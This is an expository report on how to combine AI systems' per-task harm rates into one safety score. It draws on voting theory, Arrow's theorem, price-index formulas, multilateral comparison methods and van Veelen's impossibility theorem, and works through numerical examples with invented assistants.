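Processor Y takes the longest to finish the work, but it has the best geometric mean. Smith wrote that the geometric mean is consistent, but "consistently wrong". He advised combining the times first and dividing by a baseline afterwards, if at all.

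Likewise, over 10,000 medical uses and 10,000 coding uses, assistant A causes 22 harms and B causes 18, yet A has the better geometric mean. Halving any one harm rate improves the geometric mean by the same proportion. Cutting A's medical harms from 2 to 1 therefore improves its score as much as cutting its coding harms from 20 to 10, although the second change prevents ten times as many harms.

Smith's objection only partly applies here, though. He could check each formula against the total time, because a second spent on one program is as long as a second spent on another. The total of 22 against 18 assumes that the clinic uses both functions equally often and that all harms are equally bad, so anyone who rejects those assumptions can also reject the total.

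Smith also warned that engineers often reported speeds instead of times, and that averaging speeds gave quite different results. A company could likewise report the number of uses per harm. A's figures would be 5,000 in medical advice and 500 in coding, which average 2,750, while B's would be 1,250 and 1,000, which average 1,125. A now looks more than twice as safe as B, although the data and the equal weights are the same. For speeds, Smith recommended the harmonic mean. Here it gives about 909 for A and 1,111 for B, so B is safer, as it is when the company counts harms.

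The geometric mean also fails when any rate is zero. An assistant that caused no medical harms and 500 coding harms would get a perfect score of 0. Zeros are common in safety tests because a system can easily show no failures on a given hazard in a few hundred prompts. A tester might avoid zeros by adding a small constant to every rate, but the choice of constant can then determine which assistant scores better. Adding 0.01 gives this assistant a score of about 2.2 and B about 8.9, while adding 1 gives it about 22.4 and B about 9.9.

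Most importantly, the geometric mean still requires a task list and weights. In its weighted form, each task's rate is raised to the power of the task's weight, and the weight on medical advice at which A and B tie moves from 0.625 to 1/3. Any formula will have such a tie if it changes smoothly with the weights and lets a tester put all the weight on a single task. A is safer when all the weight is on one task and B is safer when it is all on the other, so they must tie somewhere in between.

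### Tasks as voters

A tester who distrusts all these scales can discard the harm rates and keep only the order of the systems on each task. Each task then works like a voter and each system like a candidate. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) adapts eight voting rules for this purpose. The plurality rule counts the tasks on which a system ranks first. The Borda rule gives a system one point for each rival it beats on each task. The Copeland rule counts the rivals a system beats on a majority of tasks and subtracts the number that beat it on a majority.

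With one vote for medical advice and one for coding, A and B tie. On longer lists of tasks, the result depends a good deal on the voting rule. Rofin and colleagues applied five of their rules to GLUE and SuperGLUE, two benchmarks of language understanding that were standard at the time. On GLUE, all five rules put the same system first as the ordinary average did, but on SuperGLUE three of them gave a different winner. Below first place, the rankings had little in common. On GLUE, the correlation between the ranking by average and the rankings by vote ranged from about 0.4 to slightly below zero, and the human baseline rose by as many as 13 places under voting.

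Some disagreement of this kind is unavoidable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. For at least three systems and at least two tasks, no rule that turns the rankings on the tasks into one overall ranking can do all of the following:

- give a complete and consistent ranking for every possible combination of task rankings;
- rank one system above another whenever it does better on every task;
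- avoid having a dictator, meaning a single task whose order always prevails;
- decide the order of two systems only from how those two compare on each task, whatever other systems are in the test.

Arrow's theorem doesn't prove that no fair overall score exists, though people sometimes cite it for that. The theorem takes the tasks as given, and none of its conditions deals with adding or dropping one. Its condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns which other systems are in the comparison. The theorem also applies only when there are at least three systems. With two, a simple majority of tasks meets every condition, but one more task can still overturn the majority.

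Zhang and Hardt (2024) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that the theorem also covers only rules that use rankings alone. A weighted average of harm rates isn't bound by it, because adding a third system doesn't change the scores of A and B. But the average still depends on the choice of tasks, which is a separate problem from the choice of rival systems.

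Zhang and Hardt give an example of the problem with rivals. They rank models by win rate, meaning how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. This is the rule in HELM, a large suite of language-model tests. Three models compete on nine tasks, and then a fourth joins them:

| Number of tasks | Order of three models, best first | Order after model 4 joins |
|---|---|---|
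| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

At first, models 1 and 2 tie with 10 wins each. Model 4 is then added, and it loses to model 2 on all nine tasks but beats model 1 on three. Model 2 now leads with 19 wins to model 1's 16 (the paper prints 17, but its rankings give 16), even though the order of models 1 and 2 has not changed on any task.

This also happens with real systems. Rofin and colleagues started with two random systems from a leaderboard, added the others one by one, and counted how often an added system changed the order of the original pair. On GLUE, with 30 systems, the order changed about eight times per run under the Borda rule, about three times under the Copeland rule, and never under the ordinary average.

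Averages depend on the size of the gaps between models, and Zhang and Hardt tested this weakness on seven benchmarks that average scores. They mixed random labels into the answer keys of some tasks, which shrinks the gaps between models without changing their order and in effect lowers those tasks' weight. For eleven benchmarks that use rankings, they added weaker models. In both groups, the benchmarks whose tasks disagreed most about the models also had the rankings that were easiest to change. None of the 18 was better than a straight-line compromise between a benchmark that repeats one task and one that ranks models at random. These benchmarks are old, but the pattern is what one would expect from the dominance result. When tasks agree, their weights hardly matter, and the benchmark measures little more than one task would.

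### When voters have something in common

One way around Arrow's theorem is to stop requiring a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) asked whether real test results are orderly enough to allow this. Their voters are metrics such as accuracy, speed and answer length, and each metric ranks models separately in each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a knowledge test. They note that tasks could be the voters instead.

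Without some order in the rankings, majority voting can produce a cycle. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. Each model loses to another by two votes to one, so majority voting gives no overall ranking. Gordienko and colleagues searched through sets of three metrics and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

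Circles can't arise if the rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the models can be lined up so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less and less as one moves away from it in either direction. The usual example is voters who judge political parties from left to right. With single-peaked rankings and an odd number of voters, majority voting meets all of Arrow's other conditions.

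Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. In 1,426 of them, or 41%, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. This was true of 411 of the 415 combinations whose metrics were all versions of accuracy, but only 1,015 of the 3,071 that included speed or length. Single-peaked rankings were thus most common among metrics that measure nearly the same thing, where a tester least needs a voting rule. However, majority voting can give a consistent ranking even when the rankings are not single-peaked, and overall it gave one in about 94% of the individual cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. In OpenML, another collection of datasets, only four of the 80 datasets met any of the three conditions that the paper considers, though 40 gave a consistent ranking anyway.

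Rankings on safety tasks might sometimes be single-peaked. Suppose three systems lie on a line from cautious to permissive. The cautious one does best on a test of weapons requests, the permissive one on a test of legitimate security questions, and the middle one on a third task, perhaps medical advice. The middle system then beats each of the others by two tasks to one, and Arrow's problem doesn't arise.

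The result still depends on the choice of tasks. If the tester adds two more tests of weapons requests, the cautious system wins by three tasks to two. When tasks vote along such a line, the median voter's favourite wins, so anyone who adds enough tasks at one end can change the winner.

### Copies of the same task

The two extra weapons tests might be near copies of the original, and a tester could reasonably object that the three tests shouldn't get three votes. Averages have the same problem. Adding a second medical test with the same harm rates as the first has the same effect as splitting medical advice in two, as we did earlier. The equal-weight averages change from 11 for A and 9 for B to 8 and 8.67, because medical advice now has two thirds of the weight, which is above the crossover at 0.625. The geometric mean, which already favoured A, would switch to B if coding had three tests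 and medical advice only one.

Real benchmarks contain tests that nearly duplicate each other. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 models by their average on six capability tests. Scores on two of the tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96, so the average counted nearly the same thing twice. The six tests behaved like roughly two independent ones. When they drew the weights at random, the top model changed 38% of the time. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics.

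A simple remedy is to give each group of similar tasks the same total weight, as in one of the schemes for METR's tasks. Rofin and colleagues offer this as an option for their voting rules. Each of the two medical tests would then get a quarter of the total weight and coding would get half, which restores the scores of 11 and 9. But this works only if everyone agrees on which tasks belong together, and it doesn't let a task belong partly to a group.

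*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) proposes a weighting method that allows for degrees of similarity. It represents each task as a point in space, with similar tasks close together, and lists properties the weights should have. Every task should get some weight. Tasks in symmetrical positions should get equal weight, and nearly identical tasks should get nearly equal weight. A small change in the tasks should change the weights only slightly. Adding a near copy of a task should affect only the weights of tasks close to it.

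To get such weights, Berriaud and Wattenhofer draw a ball of the same radius r around each task. Where balls overlap, the volume of the overlap is divided equally among the tasks whose balls contain it. A task's weight is its share of the total volume, so a task whose ball overlaps no others is credited with the whole ball. They prove that these weights have all the properties they list when distance is ordinary straight-line distance. Exact calculation is slow with many tasks, but they show how to estimate the weights by sampling random points.

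Suppose the tasks lie on a line, so the balls are intervals of length 2r, with the two medical tests a distance of 1 apart and coding far away. With r = 1, the medical intervals overlap by 1 unit. Each medical test gets its own 1 unit plus half of the shared unit, for a total of 1.5, and coding gets 2. The weights are therefore 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which give A a score of 9.2 and B a score of 8.8, so B is safer because its score is lower. With r = 0.5, the intervals no longer overlap and each test has a third of the weight. A then scores 8 and B scores 8.67, so A is safer. The ranking reverses at r = 0.75.

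The user has to choose this radius, or a range of radii to average over, and also supply the distances. Berriaud and Wattenhofer explicitly leave the choice of distances outside their method. Distances based on subject matter could mislead, because labels are a poor guide to what a test measures. Sha and Zhao found that the 20 categories of one benchmark for calling software functions formed only about seven distinct groups.

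One could instead infer the distances from data, by treating tests as close when the same systems do well on both. These distances would then depend on which systems are in the data. Sha and Zhao found that two tests, one of mathematics and one of multi-step reasoning, had a correlation of about 0.5 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 within a selected group of 188. They attribute the difference to model size, since larger models tend to do better on both tests. If distances were based on such correlations, adding other systems to the data could change the weights and so the order of A and B, a problem that plain averages avoid.

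Within the group of 188, no score could have represented both tests well. If two tests have a correlation of ρ, no single score can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both, and this limit is 0.42 when ρ is −0.64.

Clone-robust weights protect a score against someone who adds many copies of a favourable test to the list, as long as the distances correctly identify the copies. But the weights don't depend on how often people use a system for a task or how bad the harms are. In the example with exact copies, coding gets half the weight because it is far from the medical tests, and it would get the same weight in a clinic where nobody writes code.

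## What does the theory of price indices say about measuring many things with one number?

Statistical agencies face the same basic problem as safety testers when they measure prices. Bread may get more expensive in a year when telephones get cheaper, and no single percentage describes both changes. Before an agency can say that "the price level" rose by 3%, it has to choose a basket, which is a list of goods and the quantity of each. Economists call the difficulty of choosing it the index number problem. Agencies weight the goods by what people buy, so a product that hardly anyone buys counts for little, however different it is from the others.

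The problem dates back to at least 1823, when Joseph Lowe suggested updating the basket every five years, according to *The Ottawa Group after 30 Years*, a history of the field. Work on it continues, and the theory volume of the IMF's *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025), which six international bodies produced together, runs to 433 pages.

We can apply the theory by treating a system's harm rate on a task as the task's price and the number of uses as the quantity. Total spending then corresponds to the total number of harms. The comparison has limits because harms are not goods that people buy, but the arithmetic is the same.

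### Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher

Suppose that out of every 1,000 tasks, the users of assistant A do 800 medical and 200 coding tasks, while B's users do 300 medical and 700 coding tasks. As before, A causes 2 harms per 10,000 uses in medical advice and 20 in coding, and B causes 8 and 10. If q_A(t) and q_B(t) are the numbers of uses, the two oldest standard formulas for comparing B with A are

Laspeyres = Σ_t r_B(t) · q_A(t) ÷ Σ_t r_A(t) · q_A(t)

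Paasche = Σ_t r_B(t) · q_B(t) ÷ Σ_t r_A(t) · q_B(t)

The Laspeyres index uses the basket of the starting point (A here, or last year in an inflation figure). The Paasche index uses the basket of the system or year compared with that starting point. Irving Fisher, an American economist who tested well over a hundred formulas in the 1920s, preferred the geometric mean of the two, √(Laspeyres × Paasche).

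| Basket | Harms by A per 10,000 uses | Harms by B per 10,000 uses | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's users (80% medical) | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.50 (Laspeyres) |
| B's users (30% medical) | 14.6 | 9.4 | 0.64 (Paasche) |
| Both | – | – | 0.98 (Fisher) |

B is 50% more harmful than A at the work A's users do and 36% less harmful at the work B's users do, so each group already has the assistant that is safer for its own work. On the Fisher index the two are almost equally harmful, which isn't true for either group.

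The Fisher index uses the geometric mean to avoid the baseline problem from the last section. With an ordinary average of the two indices, B would be 7% more harmful than A if we start from A, but A would be 11% more harmful than B if we start from B. The Fisher index gives 0.98 in one direction and 1.02 in the other, which are reciprocals, as they should be.

The Fisher index can also separate the systems from their use. B's users suffer 9.4 harms per 10,000 uses, 68% more than the 5.6 that A's users suffer. Swapping prices and quantities in the formula gives a Fisher index of use, which compares how dangerous the two mixtures of tasks are. This index is 1.71, and multiplying it by the index for the systems, 0.98, gives 1.68, the ratio of the two harm rates. By this account, slightly more than the whole difference comes from what B's users do with it.

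### The cost of a fixed standard of living

Households don't stick to a fixed basket, because some of them switch to coffee when tea gets dearer. The Russian economist Konüs proposed in 1924 to hold the standard of living fixed and let the basket change. Diewert (2021), in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, sets out the theory. Let C(u, p) be the least a household can spend at prices p and still reach the living standard u. Between old prices p⁰ and new prices p¹, the Konüs index is

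Konüs(u) = C(u, p¹) ÷ C(u, p⁰)

Nobody can observe this index directly, but the older formulas put limits on it. At the new prices, a household can keep its old living standard by buying its old basket, and it may find something cheaper that is just as good. The Laspeyres index, which prices the old basket, is therefore at least as high as the Konüs index for the old living standard. By the same reasoning, the Paasche index is no higher than the Konüs index for the new living standard. Konüs proved that some living standard between the old and the new has a Konüs index between the Paasche and Laspeyres indices.

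The index still depends on which living standard one holds fixed. Suppose a modest life takes 80 units of bread and 20 of electronics, and a comfortable one takes 120 of bread and 280 of electronics. Every unit costs 1, and neither good can substitute for the other. If the price of bread then rises by half and the price of electronics falls by half, these same price changes raise the cost of the modest life by 30%, from 100 to 130, and lower the cost of the comfortable one by 20%, from 400 to 320.

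This dependence disappears exactly when preferences are homothetic, which means that at given prices a richer household buys the same things as a poorer one in the same proportions, so spending shares don't change with income. Diewert gives a short proof that homothetic preferences remove the dependence. With such preferences, living standards can be numbered so that doubling every quantity doubles the standard. The cheapest bundle that reaches standard u is then u times the cheapest bundle that reaches standard 1. If c(p) is the cost of standard 1 at prices p, the cost of standard u is C(u, p) = u · c(p). The u cancels in the Konüs index, which becomes c(p¹) ÷ c(p⁰).

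For the other half, suppose that the Konüs index is the same for every u, whichever prices are compared. With the old prices p⁰ fixed, let g(p) be the index at new prices p. Then C(u, p) = C(u, p⁰) · g(p), so moving to a higher standard multiplies the cost by the same factor at all prices. By Shephard's lemma, a standard result, the quantity a household buys of a good equals the rate at which C rises with that good's price. The higher standard therefore multiplies every quantity by the same factor, and the spending shares don't change.

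Diewert credits Konüs and Byushgens with proving in 1926 that homothetic preferences give a single index, and credits the wider theory to Shephard and to Samuelson and Swamy's *Invariant Economic Index Numbers and Canonical Duality* (1974). He doesn't think the condition holds for whole households, because it implies that a household with 10% more income buys 10% more of everything, which the evidence contradicts. But he considers it an acceptable approximation within narrow groups of goods.

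### Whose preferences?

If preferences are homothetic, the index is the same for rich and poor people with the same tastes, but it can still differ between people with different tastes. For example, a household that always spends 80% of its income on rent and 20% on food, whatever the prices, has homothetic preferences, and so does one that always spends 20% on rent and 80% on food. If rent doubles and food halves in price, the Konüs index is 2^0.8 × 0.5^0.2, or about 1.52, for the first household and about 0.66 for the second. An agency that publishes a single figure has to choose one household's index or average the two.

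For AI systems, the closest equivalent of a Konüs index would compare the least harm users could incur while getting a given amount of useful work from each assistant. If all users of A and B had the same homothetic preferences and chose their tasks to keep harm down, this index would lie between the Paasche and Laspeyres figures of 0.64 and 1.50. Because this range includes 1, either assistant could be the safer one, even under assumptions much stronger than any a tester could check.

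Getting a single figure within this range requires assuming a particular form of preferences. Diewert shows that the Fisher index equals the Konüs index exactly if the living standard is the square root of a weighted sum of products of pairs of quantities. He calls a formula superlative if it is exact for a family of preferences flexible enough to approximate any smooth homothetic preferences near a given point. The Fisher index is superlative, and so is the Törnqvist index, which is a geometric mean of the price ratios weighted by each good's average share of spending in the two baskets.

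Diewert says the choice between superlative formulas usually matters little in practice, because they agree closely when prices and quantities haven't changed much. But B's harm rate is four times A's in medical advice and half A's in coding. Medical advice accounts for 28.6% of the harms to A's users and 25.5% of the harms to B's users, an average of 27.1%. The Törnqvist index is therefore 4^0.271 × 0.5^0.729, or about 0.88, against 0.98 for the Fisher index. Prices rarely move this far from one month to the next, but the failure rates of two AI systems can easily differ by a factor of four, so a tester can't count on the formulas agreeing.

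### Goods whose prices move together

The composite commodity theorem, which John Hicks stated in *Value and Capital* (1939), relies on a condition on prices instead of a special condition on preferences such as homotheticity. If the prices of a group of goods always change in the same proportion, a consumer who gets the most satisfaction they can from their budget behaves as if the group were a single good.

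To prove this, suppose every price in the group is λ times its starting value, and let X be what the group's quantities would cost at the starting prices. The consumer then spends λ · X on the group. For any X, the consumer picks the best combination of goods in the group that costs X at the starting prices. That choice doesn't depend on λ, because λ doesn't change the relative prices inside the group. The consumer therefore only has to choose between X and everything outside the group, with λ as the price of X.

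The equivalent for two AI systems is the case of proportional harm rates from the last section, which is more likely within a group of similar tasks than across all tasks. Suppose A's harm rates are 1 for questions about symptoms and 3 for questions about medicines, and B's are 4 and 12. B is then four times as harmful as A in medical advice for any mix of the two kinds of question, so a tester comparing them can merge these tasks without worrying about the weights within the group.

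This is a better reason for merging tasks than a shared subject, and it can be tested. But it has to hold for every system in the comparison, and a third assistant with rates of 3 and 2 would violate it. It also doesn't help decide how much weight to give medical advice relative to coding.

### Why Fisher's tests conflict

A different school of economists doesn't ask about preferences at all. It lists properties, called tests, that any sensible index should have, and looks for a formula that passes them. Fisher made this approach famous in 1922. Three of the properties are

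- identity: if all prices are the same in two periods, the index between them is 1, even if quantities differ;
- circularity: the index from period 0 to period 1, times the index from period 1 to period 2, equals the index from period 0 to period 2;
- factor reversal: the price index, times the quantity index that the same formula gives when prices and quantities change places, equals the ratio of total spending.

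No formula passes all three if there are at least two goods and the index must be a positive number for all positive prices and quantities. Circularity implies that one can give each period a price level, calculated from that period's data alone, so that the index between any two periods is the ratio of their levels. By the identity test, periods with the same prices have the same level whatever their quantities, so the level is a function h of prices alone. Factor reversal then requires h(p) · h(q) to be proportional to total spending p·q, meaning the sum of price times quantity over all goods. It follows that for any two price lists p and p′ and quantity lists q and q′,

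(p·q) · (p′·q′) = (p·q′) · (p′·q)

If p and q are both (2, 1) and p′ and q′ are both (1, 2), the left side is 5 × 5 = 25 and the right side is 4 × 4 = 16, which is a contradiction. Eichhorn and Voeller systematically studied such conflicts among Fisher's tests in *Theory of the Price Index* (1976).

Fisher's own formula passes identity and factor reversal but fails circularity. An index with one fixed basket for all periods passes identity and circularity but fails factor reversal. The fixed basket seems to suit a safety tester better, because circularity matters to anyone who compares more than two systems, while factor reversal matters to someone who wants to divide a change in total spending into prices and quantities, as we did with the 68% above. But a fixed basket is a set of reference tasks, so a tester who prefers it still has to choose those tasks.

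Economists disagree about which properties an index should have. For comparing two periods, Diewert (2020) finds that Fisher's formula seems to pass the largest number of reasonable tests. Diewert (2026) continues the debate in *On the Theory and Practice of Proper Indexes*, offering an alternative to the axioms of another economist, O'Donnell.

### A third system

The failure of circularity can put three systems in a circle. Let a new assistant, D, cause 8 harms per 10,000 uses in both tasks, with users who divide their work equally between the two. D is exactly as safe as B in medical advice and safer in coding, so it dominates B. These are the Fisher indices for each pair:

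| Comparison | Fisher index | Safer system |
|---|---|---|
| B relative to A | 0.98 | B |
| D relative to B | 0.87 | D |
| D relative to A | 1.02 | A |

B is safer than A, and D is safer than B, yet A is safer than D. Comparing D with A through B gives 0.98 × 0.87, or 0.85, so D looks 15% less harmful than A, but comparing them directly makes D look 2% more harmful. The results are circular because each comparison uses a different basket of tasks. A and B are compared on their own users' work, and the work of D's users counts only in comparisons that include D.

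Statisticians met this problem when comparing prices across countries, and they invented multilateral methods, which calculate all the comparisons together so that they are consistent with one another. One widely used method, called EKS or GEKS after its inventors, takes the geometric mean of the Fisher comparisons over every possible route. With three systems, the direct comparison counts twice and the route through the third system counts once. D relative to A becomes the cube root of 1.02 × 1.02 × 0.85, or 0.96, and B relative to A becomes the cube root of 0.98 × 0.98 × 1.17, or 1.04.

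The ranking is no longer circular, and the order from safest to most harmful is D, A, B. But before D was released, B ranked as safer than A. Nothing about A, B or their users' work has changed. A buyer choosing between A and B would get a different recommendation because somebody had released D.

### Van Veelen's impossibility theorem

It is natural to hope for a cleverer multilateral method without this defect. Van Veelen (2002), in *An impossibility theorem concerning multilateral international comparison of volumes*, proved that there is none, on conditions that are hard to dislike. He wanted to rank countries by how much they consume, given the price and quantity of every good in every country. A method gives each country one number, and it should meet four conditions:

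- Weak continuity: if one country ranks above another, it still does after any small enough change in the prices and quantities.
- Dependence on prices: no method that ignores prices gives the same rankings in all cases.
- Weak ranking restriction: a country that consumes more of every single good than another ranks above it.
- Independence of irrelevant countries: the ranking of two countries doesn't depend on prices or quantities in any other country.

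No method meets all four requirements when there are at least two goods and at least three countries and the method has to work for all non-negative prices and quantities.

Van Veelen's proof first shows that any such method must score each country by the same continuous function of its own prices and quantities, because other countries are irrelevant and small changes can't reverse a ranking. If prices affected this score, some basket would score lower at prices p′ than at prices p. With a tiny amount of every good added, the basket at p′ would, by continuity, still score lower than the original basket at p, even though it contains more of everything. That violates the ranking restriction, so prices can't affect the score, which contradicts the condition that they should.

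The theorem applies to AI systems if harm rates replace quantities and use replaces prices. A tester might want a ranking that reflects what each system's own users do, rates a system as more harmful if its harm rate is higher on every task, keeps two systems in the same order when a third is added, and doesn't change abruptly when the data change slightly. With three systems and two tasks, no formula meets all four conditions.

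It is a more troubling result for safety scores than Arrow's theorem, which covers only methods that discard the size of the harm rates. Van Veelen's theorem allows a method to use all the numbers. He also shows that none of the four conditions is superfluous, by describing methods that meet any three. Most of the methods he discusses have an obvious counterpart for AI systems:

| Method for countries | Counterpart for AI systems | What it gives up |
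|---|---|---|
| One fixed set of weights | The same reference tasks for every system | Dependence on each system's own use |
| GDP at exchange rates | Harms among each system's own users | A system safer on every task may rank as more harmful |
| Geary-Khamis (average prices of the whole group) | Weights from the pooled use of all systems | Independence of other systems |
| EKS | Fisher indices averaged over all routes | Independence, and the ranking restriction too |

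Counting harms among a system's own users can make a safer system look worse because of the tasks its users choose. If a copy of A caused 5% fewer harms in each task but nine tenths of its work were coding, it would cause 17.3 harms per 10,000 uses, compared with 5.6 for the original among its own users.

If tasks are weighted by their share of everyone's pooled use, adding a third assistant can reverse the ranking of A and B. Suppose A and B each have 1,000 uses, and medical advice makes up 55% of the pool. That is below the crossover of 62.5%, so B ranks as safer. Adding a third assistant with 2,000 uses, 90% of them medical, raises the medical share to 72.5%, and A then ranks as safer than B.

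Using fixed reference tasks therefore gives up the condition that is least troublesome to lose, at least for a tester who can defend the list. The ranking doesn't change when a new system appears, and a system that is safer on every task always ranks as safer. But the score no longer reflects what a particular system's users do. Van Veelen's objection that weights that ignore prices would allow anyone's guess, even one that counts a car as heavily as a tyre, also applies here.

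Economists have looked for ways around the theorem. In *Multilateral Indices*, Quiggin and van Veelen (2007) discuss an apparent conflict between the theorem and a method by Dowrick and Quiggin, which extends Fisher's index to many countries and keeps a range of its good properties. Since the theorem is valid, such a method must either violate one of the four conditions or fail for some possible data. In *Aggregation Methods in International Comparisons*, Balk reviewed fifteen multilateral methods against ten tests.

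Reddy and Plener (2006) reach a stricter conclusion in a draft paper. They prove that a system of index numbers has certain desirable properties of meaning and consistency if and only if it can be interpreted as the same measure of welfare whatever the data. They argue that comparing many countries meaningfully therefore requires a judgment about welfare from outside the data. This fits the examples above, where the Fisher and EKS formulas avoid an explicit choice of basket by taking the weights from the data. Their rankings then change with the data in ways unrelated to the systems being compared.

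### Comparing versions over time

Van Veelen points out that his theorem also holds for years instead of countries, so a developer who tracks one assistant through many versions has the same problem. A common solution is chaining, which means comparing each version with the one before and multiplying the results. An international manual of 2004 recommended chained price indices because products come and go. In many economies, 2 or 3% of the prices in a sample disappear every month, so a fixed basket soon has little to do with what people buy.

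The advice didn't always work out. In *The Chain Drift Problem and Multilateral Indexes* (Diewert, 2021) there is an example with two products. One always costs 1 and sells 100 units. The other normally costs 1 and sells 10 units, but in period 2 it goes on sale at half price and sells 5,000. In period 3 the price is back to 1 and only one unit is sold, because people have filled their cupboards. In period 4 everything is exactly as it was in period 1, so the index ought to be 1 again:

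| Index in period 4 | Fixed base | Chained |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 1.000 | 1.872 |
| Paasche | 1.000 | 0.512 |
| Fisher | 1.000 | 0.979 |

Diewert based the sale on a real Dutch detergent whose sales rose about a thousandfold at half price. The chained Fisher index shows a 2% fall in prices that never happened, and the chained Laspeyres index gives an absurd result. Economists call this chain drift. It could also affect a safety score if usage changes sharply between versions, for example because people stop using an assistant for coding after a bad release and return only slowly after it is fixed. Even if the latest version had exactly the same harm rates and users as the first, the chained score would still show progress or decline.

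Diewert lists four remedies, each with a drawback. An agency can keep a fixed base, but the results depend on which period it chose, and the basket becomes outdated. It can use a multilateral method, but then every new period changes the earlier figures. It can use the weights of a past year, but this ignores how people have since switched between products and usually puts the index off by 0.15 to 0.40 percentage points a year. Or it can drop weights, but then every product counts equally, however little households spend on it.

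Agencies that choose multilateral methods usually can't revise figures they have already published, so they have to link each new period to the old results. Diewert (2025) calls this the extension problem in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*. The Australian Bureau of Statistics calculates the index over a moving time window and joins each new window to the last. Several methods exist for joining the windows, and Diewert thinks averaging their results is safest.

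### The price of AI services

AI services now have their own price index, which raises the problem of choosing a unit as well as the problem of choosing tasks. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures how fast prices fell after adjusting for improvements in the models. The usual method for software, which tracks each product's price over its lifetime, misses most of the progress in AI because a better model often appears at about the price of the old one. Zhu combined the results of many benchmarks into an estimate of each model's capability, then measured how prices changed from month to month at constant capability.

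Between January 2025 and July 2026, the quality-adjusted price per token (the fragment of text by which providers charge) fell by about 40% a year, or 0.51 in logarithms. The 95% interval is wide, from about 10% to 59% a year. The usual method gives a fall of about 7%.

But buyers mostly care about finished work, and newer models often use more tokens per task. If the price of a token halves and a task takes three times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more. In the paper's first version, Zhu reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling while the price per token fell steeply, so whether prices were falling depended on the unit used.

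The revised version withdraws that result. One way of calculating the price per task gives an annual rise of 0.31 in logarithms, another gives a rise of 0.79, and the method Zhu had specified in advance gives a fall of 0.48. Every interval includes zero. The token counts are the weak point because Artificial Analysis, which supplied them, measured each model only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to all the earlier months. Changing the unit may well change the answer, as it did for harms per use and harms per hour, but these data can't show in which direction.

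The measured fall in AI prices also depends on the level of performance. Zhu cites an estimate by Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Because these rates differ by a factor of a hundred, a single figure for "the price of AI" is hardly useful.

Zhu's most relevant finding for a safety score is that changing the benchmarks may change the estimated price fall in a way that a check of the models' ranking would miss. Ten benchmarks link the older models to the newer ones on the capability scale. An audit found suspicious results on six of them, perhaps because models had seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old order and the new. But the estimated annual price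 fall dropped from between 40% and 59%, depending on how Zhu corrected for errors in the capability estimates, to between 29% and 32%. The difference is small enough to be chance with the correction Zhu had specified in advance, but not with the others.

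## Where does the comparison between harms and goods break down?

The formulas of price theory work on any lists of numbers, so a tester can put harm rates where an economist would put prices. But price indices also rely on facts about how people shop, and most of those facts have no equivalent for harms. The economists cited below wrote about prices and national development, not AI systems. The application of their ideas to safety scores, including the reversed substitution bias and the missing reservation price, is therefore this report's own reasoning. The figures for the invented assistants are also this report's own.

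### Harms have no market price

A statistical agency doesn't have to decide how much telephones matter compared with bread, because households have already decided by what they buy. Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, considers market prices defensible weights for national income when markets are complete, competitive and undistorted. Economists can start from market prices, but because real markets don't meet these conditions, they have to correct the prices for faults such as rationing. Ravallion would also adjust the total for inequality before treating it as a measure of welfare.

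A safety tester has only half of this information. A clinic's records can show exposure, but not how bad a wrong dose is compared with a corrupted file.

The price of the assistant doesn't measure this either. A wrong dose harms the patient, who doesn't pay for the clinic's subscription. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent email may never have used the system that wrote it. Even users who bear the harm themselves can seldom take it into account beforehand, because they wouldn't follow an answer they knew was wrong.

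A safety score is therefore harder to define than a price index, because severity has to come from another source, such as insurance premiums or a panel's judgment. It does have the small advantage that a tester can count every injured person equally, whereas spending gives rich households more influence than poor ones on a price index's weights.

### Substitution can go the wrong way

Suppose a household drinks ten cups of tea and ten of coffee a week, at 1 each, and the price of tea doubles. The old basket now costs 50% more, but a household that likes both drinks equally could switch entirely to coffee and pay no more than before. The fixed basket therefore overstates the rise in the household's cost of living, an error economists call substitution bias. Hausman (2002), in *Sources of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the CPI*, describes this bias as second-order, meaning it grows roughly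 with the square of the price changes and is tiny when they are small.

People who want to misuse an AI system have the opposite motive, since they look for the task on which its safeguards fail most often. If we read the harm rates of A and B as the rates at which harmful requests succeed, misusers of either assistant would move towards coding:

| Mix of tasks | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
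| Half medical, half coding | 11 | 9 |
| 80% coding | 16.4 | 9.6 |
| 80% medical | 5.6 | 8.4 |

When coding rises from 50% to 80% of use, A's score rises from 11 to 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 20 = 16.4. A test with fixed equal weights would still give 11, missing about a third of the harm. The error is the share of use that moves, 0.3, times the gap between a system's two harm rates. That gap is 18 for A but only 2 for B, so B's score hardly changes. Fixed weights therefore understate harm most for systems whose harm rates differ most between tasks.

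Both biases arise because the average of several numbers is never below their minimum or above their maximum. A household seeks the minimum, which is the cheapest way to live as well as before, while a misuser seeks the maximum, which is the highest failure rate.

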